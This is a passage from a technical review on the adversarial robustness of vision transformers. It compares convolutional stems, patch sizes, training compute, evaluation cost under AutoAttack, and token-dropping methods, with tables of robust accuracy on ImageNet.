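Singh and colleagues tested the reverse change on InternImage, a convolutional network whose filters can shift the points they sample. They replaced its usual convolutional stem with a 4×4 patch cut. L-infinity robust accuracy stayed at 47.0%, while l2 fell from 48.5% to 47.2% and l1 from 25.9% to 24.5%. This fits the small effect in ConvNeXt-T, but the test did not cover 16×16 cuts.

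### Overlap and filter size

The stem removes the separate patches and adds overlap at the same time. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied these two changes separately in a ResNet-50. They trained it with a one-step attack and tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ten-step PGD at 4/255.

| Filter in the first layer | Step | Overlap in pixels | Clean | Robust |
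|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 0 | 55.4 | 31.7 |
| 2×2 | 2 | 0 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| 4×4 | 3 | 1 | 55.8 | 32.4 |
| 4×4 | 2 | 2 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
| 4×4 | 1 | 3 | 56.7 | 33.2 |

Halving the side of separate patches added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, about the size of the sampling error. With the step kept at 2, replacing separate 2×2 filters with overlapping 4×4 ones added 0.9 points, so overlap helped more than smaller patches did in this network. *LeViT* (2021) notes that when filters overlap heavily, neighbouring weights in a filter receive nearly the same gradient in training, which makes the filter smooth. The separate patches of a vision transformer don't have this smoothing effect, and a rough filter responds more to the fine detail that an attacker can imitate.

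But overlap does not always help. The usual ResNet-50 stem, an overlapping 7×7 convolution followed by an overlapping pooling layer, scored 30.6%, less than separate 4×4 patches. *RobArch* (2023) reports that a ResNet-50 with a 3×3 or 5×5 first filter lost all its robustness in one-step adversarial training because the network adapted to the attack used in training.

The size of the first filter may explain why Croce and Hein doubled the l2 robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 by replacing its overlapping stem with a patch cut, while Singh and colleagues improved l2 robust accuracy by removing the patch cut. The first filter became smaller in both cases, from 7×7 to 4×4 in the ResNet-50 and from 16×16 to 3×3 in the ViT. In ConvNeXt-T stems of two convolutions, reducing the first filter from 7×7 to 5×5 raised l2 robust accuracy from 38.8% to 44.2%, and reducing it again to 3×3 raised it to 47.8%.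 Across the full reduction, l1 robust accuracy rose from 18.7% to 27.7%, while l-infinity robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 46.2%.

Their conjecture about dimension would explain why this helps. A perturbation's l2 length can be 27.7 times its largest change over a 16×16 patch, but only 5.2 times over the 27 values under a 3×3 filter, so training against l-infinity attacks should carry over better to l2 attacks with the smaller filter. The rule isn't strict, because ConvNeXt-T scored lower under l2 attacks with its own 4×4 cut (38.1%) than with a larger 5×5 first filter.

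### Easier training, extra layers or a better start

Xiao and colleagues designed the stem to make ordinary training easier, and that alone could explain the robust gain. After 100 epochs at equal compute, their small transformer had an error of 20.9% with the stem and 23.3% without it. After 400 epochs, the gap had shrunk from 2.4 points to 1.0. The stem also made the choice of optimizer much less important. In 50-epoch runs, switching from AdamW to SGD raised the error by 5.3 points with the patch version and 0.7 with the stem.

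If the stem only made adversarial training faster, its advantage should shrink in longer runs. Between 50 and 300 epochs, the advantage falls from 3.6 points to 1.7 for Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for ViT-S. The patch version gained 4.8 points from the longer training and may still have been improving, so easier optimization could still explain part of the difference.

Extra nonlinear layers are a weaker explanation. The stem that improved ViT-S by only 0.1 points also has four convolutions, each with normalization and GELU, and it uses more compute than the narrow stem that gave a 1.9-point improvement. In ConvNeXt-T, a single overlapping 7×7 convolution with GELU changed l-infinity robust accuracy by 0.1 points. When Xiao and colleagues added normalization and ReLU to the plain patch cut in ordinary training, the error went from 23.2% to 23.3%.

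The small models with a stem also had an extra 100 epochs of ordinary training, but this did not give them higher clean accuracy, which ended 0.5 to 1.0 points below that of the patch versions. The comparison of five stems is better evidence of the stem's effect, because it left out the extra epochs and the standard stem still gained 4.1 points. The gain was 2.6 points when both versions started from random weights, so the advantage does not depend on pre-training, though pre-training may enlarge it.

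Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the cut's coarseness. They built four stems of roughly equal compute, each of which applied three 3×3 convolutions, then a patch cut of 2×2, 4×4, 8×8 or 16×16 positions, and produced 196 tokens. The error after 50 epochs was 24.3%, 24.3%, 25.1% and 26.2%, compared with 24.0% for the fully convolutional stem and 27.7% for the plain patch cut. A coarser cut seems to hurt clean accuracy at a fixed token count, although the stems with larger cuts also had narrower convolutions. Adversarially training these four stems would be a much better test than comparing ViT-S with ConvNeXt-T.

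The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) relies on Singh and colleagues for its comparison of stems, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated that comparison in vision transformers. The survey reports that the convolutional stem significantly improves both ViT and ConvNeXt, which overstates the gain for ConvNeXt under l-infinity attacks.

### The opposite result without adversarial training

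In normally trained models, putting convolutions before the transformer seems to make it easier to attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* compares ViT-B/16 with a hybrid that makes its tokens from ResNet-50 features. The hybrid had higher clean accuracy (84.0% against 75.7%) but lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 (27.7% against 39.8%). T2T-ViT-14, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring ones, had a robust accuracy of 12.9%, but it was also smaller than the plain transformers and was not pre-trained on a larger dataset.

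The same paper traces the weakness to fine detail. Its experiments split finished PGD perturbations into spatial frequencies and added either the coarse or the fine part to the image. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, the hybrid's accuracy was 79.0% with the coarse part and 7.3% with the fine part, while ViT-B/16's was 55.8% and 33.4%. The paper proposes that convolutions help a network learn edges and fine lines, which improve clean accuracy but are easy for a small perturbation to change.

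This is compatible with the gains that Singh and colleagues found. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, even a fragile one. Adversarial training penalizes features that a perturbation of 4/255 can overturn, so a network may use the same convolutions to learn more robust features. The two attack budgets, 0.001 and 4/255, are also very different.

According to Xiao and colleagues, the hybrid design also has many more convolutional layers before the transformer, 40 compared with about five in their own stem. Because a ResNet does so much of the hybrid's processing, the hybrid may inherit a ResNet's weaknesses. Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from normally trained transformers with the short stem. Attacking those starting models and their patch versions at a budget of 0.001 would show whether a few convolutions are enough to cause the weakness.

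## What extra tokens cost in adversarial training

A convolutional stem adds about 8% to the compute of a ViT-S, while halving the patch size from 16 to 8 pixels multiplies its compute by 4.9. The absolute increase is larger in adversarial training because every attack step runs the network again. Smaller patches are worth using only if they raise robust accuracy more than a wider network or longer training would for the same compute.

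### The cost of one layer

Take a transformer layer that processes N tokens of D entries each, and count a multiplication and an addition as one operation. The layer's work has five parts:

- Computing a query, a key and a value for every token takes 3ND² operations.
- Scoring every query against every key takes N²D.
- Mixing the values with the attention weights takes another N²D.
- A linear map on the result takes ND².
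- The two-layer network that follows expands each token to 4D entries and shrinks it back, which takes 8ND².

The total is

$$12ND^2 + 2N^2D$$

*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives the same count, apart from some very small terms. The first term covers work on individual tokens and grows in proportion to N. The second covers comparisons between tokens and grows with N². The ratio of the second to the first is N/(6D), so the second is larger only above 6D tokens, which is 2,304 for ViT-S (D = 384) and 4,608 for ViT-B (D = 768).

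The table shows the formula's results for the 12 layers of ViT-S, in GFLOPs per image. They include the class token and the patch embedding.

| R | P | N | Work on single tokens | Comparing tokens | Total | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 16 | 196 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 288 | 16 | 324 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| 384 | 16 | 576 | 12.4 | 3.1 | 15.5 | 3.4 |
| 224 | 8 | 784 | 16.7 | 5.7 | 22.4 | 4.9 |
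| 224 | 4 | 3,136 | 66.7 | 90.7 | 157.4 | 34 |

Switching to 8-pixel patches quadruples the token count from 196, and most of the added compute comes from passing the extra tokens through the same matrices. Attention's quadratic term, which papers on efficient transformers usually stress, is only 8% of total compute at 196 tokens and about a quarter with 8-pixel patches.

Doubling the resolution to 448 pixels with 16-pixel patches also gives 784 tokens and takes nearly the same compute, 22.6 GFLOPs. In ordinary training, Wang and colleagues found that Adventurer-Base had 0.4 points higher clean accuracy with the larger image than with the smaller patches.

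### Attack steps multiply the bill

Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update takes one more of each. Training with K attack steps therefore needs K + 1 pairs of passes per image per epoch, so 300 epochs with two attack steps need 900 pairs per image.

This count, which Singh and colleagues use to compare training costs, somewhat overstates the price of an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, point out that an attack needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. Its backward pass costs about as much as a forward pass, while the backward pass of a weight update costs about twice as much. Measured in forward passes, an attack step costs 2 and a weight update 3, so K steps multiply the cost of ordinary training by

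$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

For two steps this is 2.3 instead of 3. The loss function also affects compute. Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe uses ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, which needs the network's output on both the clean and the attacked image. It takes as much compute as 27 forward passes per image, nine times as much as ordinary training.

Adversarial training multiplies compute by the same factor for every patch size, so ViT-S/8 still needs 4.9 times as much as ViT-S/16. But the absolute gap widens. With two attack steps, each training image takes about 32 GFLOPs with 16-pixel patches and about 157 with 8-pixel patches.

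### Memory and training time

Wang and colleagues estimated the compute needed for ordinary training of DeiT-Base at 224 pixels on an A100 GPU. The last column gives the formula's predicted increase in operations.

| P | Memory per image | GPU-hours per epoch | Relative time | Relative operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62 MB | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 252 MB | 1.86 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1,024 MB | 9.79 | 27 | 25.5 |
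| 2 | 4,057 MB | 80.06 | 222 | 226 |
| 1 | 16,118 MB | 967.99 | 2,689 | 2,885 |

The formula predicts training time quite well over this range. Memory grows only in proportion to the token count because the researchers used FlashAttention, which computes attention in blocks and never stores the full table of attention weights. Storing those tables for 12 heads in each of 12 layers, at two bytes per weight, would take another 177 MB per image at P = 8 and 2.8 GB at P = 4.

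Attack steps add time but hardly any memory, since the GPU can discard the intermediate results of one step before it starts the next. Patch size therefore determines whether a training run fits in memory. Singh and colleagues trained their ViT-B on eight 40 GB GPUs in batches of 864 images, or 108 per GPU. By Wang and colleagues' figures, 108 images take about 7 GB with 16-pixel patches, 27 GB with 8-pixel patches and 111 GB with 4-pixel patches, not counting the weights. With 4-pixel patches, each GPU would have to process its 108 images in several smaller groups.

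### Running AutoAttack

An image that survives AutoAttack takes the most compute to test. The two versions of APGD together run 1,000 steps on it. Croce and Hein note that each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so these steps take about as much compute as 2,000 forward passes. Square Attack's 5,000 queries bring the total to at least 7,000, not counting FAB.

For a model with 40% robust accuracy, the 2,000 of RobustBench's 5,000 images that withstand the attack take about 14 million forward passes, or 3% of the compute for a 50-epoch training run with two attack steps. Testing on all 50,000 validation images raises that share to nearly a third. Smaller patches increase the compute for training and testing in proportion, so the shares stay the same, but the larger test becomes harder to fit in a compute budget.

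Attacks that use less compute are a poor substitute for the full AutoAttack when the expected difference between patch sizes is only about one point. The shortened attack that Singh and colleagues used in some experiments gives results about one to two points away from those of the full AutoAttack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) proposes a test that uses less compute by choosing better starting points for each model and no longer attacking images that prove hard to break. The paper evaluates this test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, so its accuracy on robust ImageNet transformers with long token sequences is an open question.

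### Smaller patches against a wider network

Singh and colleagues trained plain ViTs of three sizes for 50 epochs, with heavy augmentation and two attack steps. They also trained the smallest for 300 epochs. The table shows the robust accuracy of these models under AutoAttack, and the training compute that a ViT-S/8, which they did not train, would need. Training compute is relative to the first row.

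| Model | GFLOPs per image | Epochs | Training compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 4.6 | 50 | 1.0 | 39.2 |
| ViT-M/16 | 8.0 | 50 | 1.7 | 47.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.6 | 50 | 3.8 | 50.0 |
| ViT-S/8 | 22.4 | 50 | 4.9 | not tested |
| ViT-S/16 | 4.6 | 300 | 6.0 | 44.0 |

ViT-S/8 would need to gain 10.8 points of robust accuracy over ViT-S/16 to match ViT-B/16, and it would still use 27% more compute. If robust accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, as the step from ViT-S to ViT-B might suggest, a larger network using 4.9 times the compute of ViT-S/16, the same as ViT-S/8, would gain about 13 points. The gains in clean accuracy from smaller patches suggest that ViT-S/8 would gain closer to one point.

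That bar is probably too high, because 50 epochs are too few for the ViT-S. In the longest runs with a convolutional stem, ViT-S reached 48.1% and ViT-B reached 54.7%. This 6.6-point gap lowers the bar to about 8. The models also started from different public weights with different training histories, so some of the gap may not be due to model size.

How much a wider model improves robustness also depends heavily on the training recipe. Wu and colleagues trained with a single attack step from a random starting point. Against a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, their ViT-S reached 33.8% accuracy and their ViT-B 33.4%, so the extra width didn't help. Their larger models tended to overfit to the training attack, and some runs collapsed to zero accuracy. Even a small gain from smaller patches would look good against that baseline.

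In ordinary training, shrinking the patches can be as good a use of compute as enlarging the network. Wang and colleagues found that going from ViT-Base/16 to ViT-Base/8 at 128 pixels gave about as much clean accuracy for the compute as going to ViT-Large/16. For Adventurer-Base at 224 pixels, shrinking the patches was a better use of compute than adding parameters, which stopped helping at about 760 million.

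Wang and colleagues increased DeiT-Base's token count from 64 to 256 at an input resolution of 128 pixels. Keeping the 16-pixel patches and interpolating between their tokens raised clean accuracy by 0.1 points, while switching to 8-pixel patches raised it by 2.9 points. This weakens the case that smaller patches might help robust models simply by adding computation, and suggests that the benefit depends on fine detail.

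The compute required is not a good reason to leave the comparison undone. A 50-epoch run of ViT-S/8 with two attack steps would take between 60 and 430 A100-hours, depending on whether one extrapolates from the training speed of Wang and colleagues or of Wu and colleagues. Singh and colleagues used about 20,000 A100-hours for their whole study. Debenedetti and colleagues also showed how to reduce the compute such experiments need. They tuned their recipe on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and only then checked it on the full dataset.

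### More epochs and more attack steps

Unlike extra tokens or extra width, longer training and stronger training attacks require no extra compute once the model is in use. Singh and colleagues compared these options most fully for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that uses about as much compute as ViT-S.

| ConvNeXt-T trained by | Stem | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Robust accuracy |
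|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | patches | 110 | 1 | 220 | 44.4 |
| Singh and colleagues | patches | 50 | 2 | 150 | 46.5 |
| Singh and colleagues | convolutional | 50 | 1 | 100 | 46.4 |
| Singh and colleagues | convolutional | 50 | 2 | 150 | 47.5 |
| Singh and colleagues | convolutional | 300 | 2 | 900 | 49.5 |
| Singh and colleagues | convolutional | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 50.2 |

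Adding a second attack step raised robustness by 1.1 points and required 50% more passes, while a third raised it by another 0.7 points and required 33% more. Training for six times as many epochs added 2.0 points. In the first two rows, the second network was 2.1 points more robust after fewer passes, which shows that a better training recipe can help more than additional passes. However, that network started from a well-trained ordinary model, and the pass count excludes that model's training.

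ViT-S gained more from longer training, adding 4.8 points with six times the epochs. If the gain is again assumed to be logarithmic, 4.9 times the epochs would add about 4 points, so 8-pixel patches would have to add roughly as much to compete with longer training. But longer training was itself a poor use of compute for this model. ViT-M/16 reached 47.2% after 50 epochs, 3.2 points more than ViT-S/16 after 300, with less than a third of the training compute.

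The best split between model size and training length also depends on the data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and found that, with high-quality generated images, model size and the number of training images should grow at about the same rate. Using the same training budget as the previous record holder, a 267-million-parameter network, they trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images. The smaller network reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the larger one, and needed less than a third of the compute to classify an image. These laws have no term for token count, and varying the patch size of the ViT-B/2 models on CIFAR-10 would be a natural way to add one.

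### Dropping tokens during training

A transformer can process any number of tokens, so it can be trained on some of an image's patches and tested on all of them. Wu and colleagues first dropped 40% of the input patches at random, which also stabilized training but made the final network less robust. Robustness probably fell because the attack has no gradient for the pixels in a dropped patch and so leaves them unperturbed.

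The AGAT method starts with every patch. After each attention layer, it adds up the attention each token received from the others and drops the tokens with the lowest totals. A 12-layer model loses about 10% of its remaining tokens per layer, so the last layer processes 31% of the original tokens. The first layer still processes the whole image, so the training attack gets a gradient for every pixel. The dropped tokens mostly come from the background.

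The table gives accuracies after 300 epochs of training at 224 pixels with a one-step attack at 4/255. Robust accuracy is measured under 100 steps of PGD, and the hours are for eight A100 GPUs.

| Model | Tokens in training | GFLOPs | Hours | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | all | 4.6 | 47 | 66.9 | 33.8 |
| ViT-S | random 60% | 2.7 | 33 | 60.2 | 28.9 |
| ViT-S | AGAT | 2.6 | 32 | 66.1 | 33.4 |
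| ViT-B | all | 17.5 | 86 | 65.2 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B | random 60% | 10.5 | 55 | 61.2 | 30.0 |
| ViT-B | AGAT | 10.1 | 56 | 67.9 | 34.8 |

AGAT cut training time by about a third. ViT-S lost 0.4 points of robust accuracy with AGAT, compared with 4.9 points when dropping tokens at random. ViT-B gained 1.4 points with AGAT, probably because dropping tokens stabilized an unstable baseline. But when AGAT saved 60% of the compute instead of 40%, robust accuracy fell to 32.1% for ViT-S and 32.9% for ViT-B.

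These networks are far less robust than those of Singh and colleagues, whose plain ViT-S reached 44.0% under the stronger AutoAttack. A network that makes better use of the background might lose more when training drops the background. AdvXL avoids part of this risk by using short token sequences only in pre-training and then finishing training with all the tokens.

With 8-pixel patches, AGAT would reduce the compute for training ViT-S from 22.4 to about 12 GFLOPs per pass, still 2.6 times as much as an ordinary ViT-S/16 needs. Neighbouring small patches often show nearly the same thing, so a higher dropping rate might work, but Wu and colleagues tested only the usual patch sizes. AGAT also saves compute only during training, because classifying an image with the finished model or attacking that model still requires processing all 784 tokens.

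### Cheaper attention

Replacing attention with an operator whose compute grows linearly in N removes only the quadratic term. For ViT-S/8, this could save at most 5.7 of 22.4 GFLOPs, and the model would still need 3.6 times as many operations as ViT-S/16. The saving becomes large only with smaller patches. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) reports that with 2-pixel patches, attention needs about six times as many operations as HyenaND, an operator based on long convolutions. That comparison did not involve adversarial training.

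XCiT, whose attention compares feature channels, is the best evidence that attention can use less compute without reducing robustness. Singh and colleagues list two small models that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with the same recipe at 224 pixels. XCiT-S12 reached 41.8% robust accuracy with 4.8 GFLOPs, and ViT-S reached 37.9% with 4.6. But XCiT also makes its tokens with convolutions. That change improved Singh and colleagues' ViT-S by about as much, so XCiT's attention may have contributed little to the gain. The attention also saves little compute with 16-pixel patches.

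### Token merging and pruning in recent work

Token merging averages similar tokens as the image passes through the network, and pruning discards tokens that seem unimportant. Both can speed up a trained model without retraining. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much they reduce the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained transformer. In *Prune-and-Merge*, Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues (2026) combine the two and report stable predictions, tested under common image transformations rather than attacks. *Later Is Better* (2026) examines token reduction when the test images differ from the training images, and describes the robustness of models that use token reduction as largely unexamined.

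*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), one of the few recent studies with gradient attacks, trains transformers to choose a limited set of tokens for each image. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy under PGD was 9.4% with the tightest token budget and 1.0% for an ordinary DeiT-S. The advantage almost vanished at half the full budget, where accuracy was 1.3%. Scores this low are weak evidence about adversarially trained models. Selecting tokens can also interrupt the gradient that PGD follows, so a stronger attack might remove the difference.

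If a method decides for each image how many tokens to process, an attacker can try to slow the model down instead of making it wrong. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) covers attacks that make such models keep more tokens. Adversarial training and caps on the token count reduce the damage but do not eliminate it. AGAT is not open to this attack because it drops a fixed share of tokens, and only during training.

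*Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds a few learned tokens to a model whose weights stay fixed. This takes far less compute than adversarial training and hardly lengthens the sequence. But the defence relies on keeping the tokens secret, and the reported gains are against attackers who don't know them. Those gains are therefore not comparable with the robust accuracies of adversarially trained transformers on RobustBench.
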